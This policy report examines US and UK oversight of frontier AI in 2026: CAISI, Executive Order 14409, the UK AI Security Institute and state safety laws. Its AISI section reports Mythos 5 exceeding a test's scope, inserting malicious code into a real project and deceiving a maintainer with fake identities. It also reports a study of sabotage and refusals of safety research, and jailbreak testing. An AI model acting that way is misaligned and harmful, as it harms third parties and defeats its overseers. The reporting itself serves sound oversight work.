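The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the cost of the limited centre. It had prepared the request before Mythos came out. In November 2026, a month into that fiscal year, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

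The administration could have given CAISI far more money than it did without waiting for Congress. NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and IFP considers roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. The difference between $15 million and $84 million is about 9 per cent of that flexible part, though moving the money would hurt other research.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

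Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies, but must first consult CISA and White House officials. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

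The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

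Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still follow the order. The order does not let officials delay a release if the tests go badly, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability because it has its own specialists and secure facilities. CAISI isn't named in the order, and its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the reviews are too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

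### What agencies have carried out

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies could choose to join. It launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. It is supposed to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and get the most urgent ones patched. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports, but the announcement included no figures.

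Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, thought a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon University group handling the reports did not have enough analysts, and that the Treasury lacked the experience and relationships for the job. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

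Alex Stamos, another security executive, pointed out that Congress had given CISA this role before the Trump administration cut the agency back. He wanted the government to restaff CISA instead of starting again elsewhere. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but rebuilding the agency would have taken longer than the 30 days the order allowed.

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline of 1 August. The administration decided not to publish it, and it was still unavailable on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check the NSA's progress on them either.

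### Who wrote the secret framework

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework's contents on 4 August, citing people briefed on that day's White House meetings with industry. It reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various administration officials would take part, and no single agency would be responsible.

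The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Testing these before release would be especially useful, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. Staff from Nvidia, the chipmaker whose chief executive advocates open models, took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Their participation doesn't show that Nvidia obtained the exclusion, and the administration may have had its own reasons.

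The order assigns the most technical operative content, the tests and the threshold, to government agencies. Companies had more say over the procedure around them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. At an August meeting, the White House showed companies the final version but did not let them scan or photograph it. They have since had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

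One person familiar with the framework summed up its definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, a developer must first decide for itself whether a model is worth showing to the government. The NSA's director can apply the classified threshold only to models that developers choose to submit.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published hacking tests could help attackers choose a model, and developers could train models to do well or badly on them. But even when the Fed kept its stress test models secret, it published each bank's results, and banks knew whether the test applied to them.

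The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Many regulators, including the Fed, do both jobs, but the Fed has a separate team to check its own models. The federation proposes that independent research centres provide a similar check. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a preliminary screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether they face a review. Publishing a computing threshold would probably not harm security, because it would reveal nothing about the tests.

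Secrecy also makes it very hard to prove or rule out regulatory capture. Outsiders could follow the EU's code of practice through three published drafts, but they cannot see what American companies asked the White House to change. Smaller developers had no part in the talks. Critics cited by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, fear that the government is giving their larger rivals a head start, which would fit Stigler's theory. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

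### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls removed the models from public access altogether.

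Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a wider release in early July. By November, Anthropic was offering a newer Fable model to the general public.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of public rules, court review and explicit authority from Congress. Two cases in one month do not prove that a permanent system exists, but a developer that saw the government take a rival's product off the market would probably hesitate to refuse a request.

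The episode suggests that a shortage of experts was not the government's only problem. Officials had enough power, or at least enough leverage, to stop a release within weeks, but they had not published a test result or a criterion that others could use to judge the decision.

### Directors leave and reports stop

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

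His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head. There was still no permanent head in November.

The centre also became less open. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website six days later. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion removed the official account of what the companies had agreed to, though it did not by itself cancel the agreements.

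By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Officials may have good reason to withhold some findings about hacking, but that would not explain a halt to all reports. Officials can still use unpublished reports, but customers cannot use them to compare products, and other testers cannot check them for mistakes.

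In the autumn, CAISSI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Better coordination would have helped in April, when some agencies had access to Mythos and CISA did not. Yet the force did not include CISA when Trump announced it in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

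Access to political leaders can help a safety agency, as it apparently did after the offshore regulator was split. But the White House also wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China's, and a damaging test result could hinder that goal. If the centre published its findings regularly, outsiders could see whether the new arrangement had affected them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigations

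The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, can demand records that CAISSI can only request. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

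The FTC did not need an AI law for any of this, because it is using its general power against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a deception case, it compares what a company told customers with what the company did. This takes much less technical knowledge than setting a limit on dangerous capabilities, but it holds a company only to its own promises. A developer that promises six safety tests and runs five therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises none.

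The FTC can bring an unfairness case against a company that has broken no promise, but it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. For an AI model, that could mean estimating how likely a safeguard was to fail and what a better one would have cost. The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to help its lawyers with such questions. The office was not designed to test frontier models, so the FTC would probably need help from outside experts or CAISI.

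The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general law. Instead, it often settles for an order that can last 20 years, and fines the company for breaking that order. Such an order could impose detailed safety requirements on a developer, though the FTC would have to negotiate them with the developer it was investigating.

### Congress without its technology office

Congress once had its own technical experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of just over $20 million when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. That budget would be more than $40 million in today's money, well over twice CAISI's budget in 2026.

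The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics thought the office was slow and its work was available elsewhere. Congress still gets technical advice from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. But the White House would not release its AI framework in 2026, so several senators had to write to the administration to ask what was in it, and even the best advisers could not have assessed it.

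The old office would have been little help in the first weeks after Mythos. Its major studies often took more than a year, and it had no laboratories for testing technology. It might have been more useful beforehand, by preparing a detailed proposal for AI model testing that Congress could have taken up in April.

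## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Britain already had the kind of testing body that the United States lacked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and over two years' experience testing frontier models. But like CAISSI, it depended on companies to share their models voluntarily, and Parliament had passed no frontier AI law.

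### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and gave it £100 million, without waiting for a disaster. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, later wrote that the department responsible for it employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. In November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

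AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The science and technology department reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

AISI recruited many of its senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI, and its first chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To attract such people, AISI pays technical staff an allowance on top of ordinary civil service salaries. Job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, more than half of which was the allowance. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has brought top technical talent into government even though it still pays less than the private sector.

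Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that such recruits may see AI companies' problems as the companies do. Irving is one counterexample. After leaving AISI, he said publicly that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). People also move from government to the companies. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

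### What AISI can test

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write research code, including code for safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage but frequent refusals to do the work. Refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the user can see it, but it may slow a company's safety research.

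The strength of a "no sabotage" result depends on the number of test runs. If testers find no sabotage in 300 independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model commits sabotage in less than about 1 per cent of such runs (0.99^300 is about 0.05). That confidence applies to real work only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, which the method might not catch.

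Few governments could run such a study on a model before its release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in July that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

AISI's findings have changed some products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. AISI's testers also look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to hours, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, although every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. AISI deserves only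 part of the credit for this improvement, because companies also test their own safeguards and have commercial reasons to strengthen them. Britain has no binding rules on frontier models that AISI's findings could change.

### The test that reached the real internet

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The team traced the data to a routine test in which models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

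AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and some runs reused accounts that an earlier run had left online, so the runs were not all independent.

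The incident also exposed weaknesses in AISI's safeguards. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access, as testers often do to measure a model's full abilities. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by AISI's account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. A general security alert revealed the behaviour three days after it began on 25 July, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

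Hiring experts did not prevent these failures. AISI's precautions suited weaker models, much as the FAA's early review of the 737 MAX had covered a weaker version of the plane's software. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and AISI is adding live monitoring and checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

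AISI's published account is some evidence of its independence, since it named the models of two companies that AISI relies on for access. But Byrne (2026) complained in a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to MPs' request for a meeting. AISI then offered a date when the MPs would be unavailable.

Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of its persistence in trying to solve the challenge. Early evidence was mixed on whether the model knew it was acting against real people or believed it was in a fictional test. AISI planned to investigate further with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its staff had already reviewed every run themselves, so they did not have to depend on the companies' account.

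### What companies can withhold

AISI has access agreements with the major developers, but it cannot block a release, fine a company or force a developer to hand over a model. Narayan told MPs, "We cannot stop those models", and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Companies can restrict AISI's tests without refusing them. At the same hearing in July, the MP Charlie Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee details. Both could be right, because a team can run many tests on a model without seeing the version that goes on sale.

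AISI's access to models was uneven from the start. Companies had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley summit, but Computer Weekly describes a 2024 report that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In July 2026, Narayan nevertheless argued that the voluntary system worked. He said that companies cooperated because Britain had built up "state capacity", and that any move to legal powers had to be judged by whether it would preserve AISI's access.

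Eleven weeks later, Britain lost its early access to new American models after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep them from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could still use publicly available models like any customer, but it needed the companies' help to test them with safeguards switched off.

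The White House reversed its decision after 17 days, following lobbying by Narayan. AISI's expertise may have made it easier to argue for restoring access, but it had not prevented the loss of access. Narayan's argument in July had assumed that companies decided what to share with AISI, and the White House showed that it could also influence what they shared.

### The law that ministers promised

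After the 2024 election, the new Labour government agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult soon on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would also make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding.

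By July 2025 ministers were emphasising a different approach. In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to a question about giving AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025) said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A medical regulator might oversee a program that diagnoses patients, and a financial regulator one that approves loans, but neither would be responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone hack a power station. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) took the same position in April and described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions.

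The government moved closer to legislation in October 2026, the day after news broke that AISI had regained access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. These could include ways of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government then proposed a new clause that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

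On 18 November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or halt their deployment. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act if AISI judges its model less safe than the company does.

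A British law would have limited force against foreign developers. Britain could fine a company that does business in the country or restrict its sales there. A legal duty to share models might have helped in September by giving companies a reason to refuse the White House's request. It would have helped less against a binding American order, such as the export controls that Washington imposed on Anthropic's models in June. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could leave the British market, and AISI would lose its early access anyway.

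### Whether AISI makes a good law more likely

AISI had tested dozens of models while ministers put off the frontier AI legislation they had promised. Explaining the delay in July, Narayan said the government had limited bargaining power because no leading developer of large language models was based in Britain, and that he did not want to risk the access it already had. More researchers would not have solved either problem, so a shortage of experts does not explain why Britain has no such law.

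Supporters of AISI can reply that its work will help Parliament write a competent law later, and there is some evidence for this. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so officials would not have to borrow a company's test procedure. AISI also knows from experience what a law on access should specify, including access to the final version of a model and enough time to test it. It is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and it gave evidence to the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*.

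All of this evidence is indirect, because Parliament has not yet passed a law that AISI helped to write. The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of defined risk thresholds and acceptable harms, so after three years of testing, Britain still has no agreed standard for a model to pass. AISI can measure how often a model attacks a real target, but it has no mandate to decide what rate is acceptable. The committee thinks the government should make such decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them.

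AISI's success may have delayed legislation. When MPs asked Narayan in July whether relying on companies' goodwill was satisfactory, he pointed to the access AISI had already gained and asked why the UK should switch to another system.

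## State AI laws in the United States: company-written safety plans and outside audits

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws of the kind British ministers promised and then put off. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its plan, but developers choose which commitments to include.

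### What the legislators wrote

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework". The New York State Senate (2026) bill that became the final RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have almost the same clause.

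The framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, security, outside testing and the company's internal use of its models. One of the ten is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The statutes do not set those thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

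The legislators did choose which companies and harms to cover. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological weapon attack.

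| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
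| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The computing threshold may already be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The statutes count fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If Kaplan's figures do too, some of the world's most capable models fall outside all three laws. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still needs a framework, but the framework only has to cover models above the threshold.

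### A threshold the company chose

Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. If Anthropic had put that threshold in its California framework, the state's attorney general could check whether the company had carried out the assessment it described, published a summary and applied the safeguards it had tied to the threshold.

He could also sue if the company made a materially misleading statement about whether it had met the threshold. But SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic called its November 2026 assessment uncertain, so a case over that assessment would be hard to win. He could not make the company lower the threshold to, say, a 50 per cent increase in pace, or use a different kind of evidence.

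A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can also raise the threshold first. It must then publish the revised safety plan and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification.

New York's law gives officials slightly more power than California's or Illinois's. California and Illinois require a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A New York prosecutor could therefore argue that a vague framework breaks the law even if the company follows it. The state's new AI office can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more.

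### Why the states left the content to companies

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* attributes the bill's failure to a campaign by Silicon Valley. Newsom argued that regulation has to keep pace with the technology and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report promoted a "trust, but verify" approach, according to a California State Senate press release. SB 53 drew on the report. Leaving the tests to companies helps regulation keep pace with the technology, because a developer can revise a test in weeks, while a legislature may need years.

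New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill that banned developers from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. A developer could have violated this ban even if it had kept every promise it made. But the bill did not define an unreasonable risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill into line with California's law.

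The original bill would also have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act lets developers redact what they publish and doesn't require them to send officials the full text, though the new office may write a rule requiring it.

Neither retreat proves regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since Hochul had identified a real defect. A state with its own AI specialists might have fixed it by defining a test. Few states have such specialists, and California has struggled with a much simpler task. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, reports that the department polled agencies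 in two emails and announced that they used no such systems. Yet the state's unemployment insurance programme was using an algorithm to score applications by how likely they were to be fraudulent.

Siegel Singh blames a shortage of technical talent, which may be part of the explanation. But phoning the unemployment office doesn't require an understanding of machine learning, so lack of effort probably mattered too.

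### Promises a state can enforce

The state laws fill part of a gap in federal consumer protection by requiring every large developer to make commitments on the same ten subjects. They also make it harder for a developer to weaken a commitment quietly. New York's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all gave consistent and sufficient information.

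The laws may also discourage precise commitments. One developer might promise to run ten tests of whether its models can help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above 20 per cent. Another might promise to assess biological risks "using appropriate methods". If each runs only two tests, the first has plainly broken its framework, while the second can argue that two were appropriate. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to use the second wording. Publicity may encourage precision, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, but only if they notice what a company has left out.

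As a remedy, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill in May that would require the state office to write minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would restore the idea behind the abandoned ban, but give officials about two years to work out what it means.

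### Ten posts in California and a new office in New York

California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two posts and $618,000 for this work (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026), compared with three posts and $668,000 for the office to help local governments plan for evacuating pets.

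The two AI posts were for setting up ways to receive the reports. The budget proposed another eight posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which can sue developers under SB 53. Ten people could read a few companies' frameworks and pursue an obvious breach, perhaps with hired expert witnesses, but they could not routinely repeat developers' tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff for that work.

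New York put its AI office, known as DIGIT, inside its financial regulator. The office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul announced his appointment in September 2026, just over three months before the law was due to take effect. In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a separate AI enforcement unit, which had a leader and was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

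Money should be less of a problem in New York and Illinois, because large developers there must pay for administering the laws. If New York's office cost $5 million a year and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The levy could pay for engineers as well as lawyers, though the state would still have to recruit them.

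Employees can tell a small office what it would not find on its own. In California, employees who report serious risks can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, although James's office has opened a portal for technology workers.

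The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of that, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Under all three laws, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, not injured members of the public.

### California sues OpenAI

California took the first major action against a frontier developer, over incidents in which AI models caused trouble outside the company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the state opened a formal investigation in August into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September and sued the company in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*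 (2026), the department alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance, an old legal doctrine, covers conduct that harms or endangers the community. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, and the company would then face a limit on its conduct that it had not written itself.

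The new laws might not require developers to report a similar incident. New York and Illinois count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's hack of another company would also count if the model had deceived its own developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody and cost less than $1 billion, even though officials would learn a lot from it.

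### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the version the Illinois Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer still has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

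The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks. A company that set a dangerously high threshold and kept to it could therefore pass. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. Until someone writes them, the first auditors and their clients will largely decide what counts as a proper audit.

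The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Illinois could therefore find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a poor one, and it has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

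### What a credible audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry. They would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and would examine security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. They would need access to staff and to confidential material, including the models' internal workings and training processes.

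To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also urges work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds and review that finding after a major release or incident. A yearly report would not be enough, because a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

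Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have deeper access and examine the whole organisation. The third and fourth are not yet feasible; the fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

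No organisation can therefore carry out an audit at the two highest levels. How many could do so at the lower levels depends on the standard used, because there is no established accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors. Probably a handful of specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, have relevant experience. Staff from both groups co-wrote the paper, and such groups could gain work if audits became compulsory. However, the paper also warns that auditors must not grow faster than their quality allows, which runs against that interest.

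Illinois may have more eligible auditors because its requirements are less strict. An auditor needs experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by using subcontractors. Such a firm might be good at checking whether a company followed its procedures. It is harder to judge whether those procedures would catch a dangerous model, and the subcontractors able to do that would mostly come from the same small pool of experts.

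### Licensing the auditors

A second bill from Gounardes would have New York accredit auditors. It proposes yearly "third party verification" of developers (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers could at first choose any auditor without a financial stake in them, but from 2029 they would have to choose one that the state had accredited for its expertise and its handling of conflicts of interest. The state could withdraw accreditation and stop auditors' staff from moving straight to jobs at developers.

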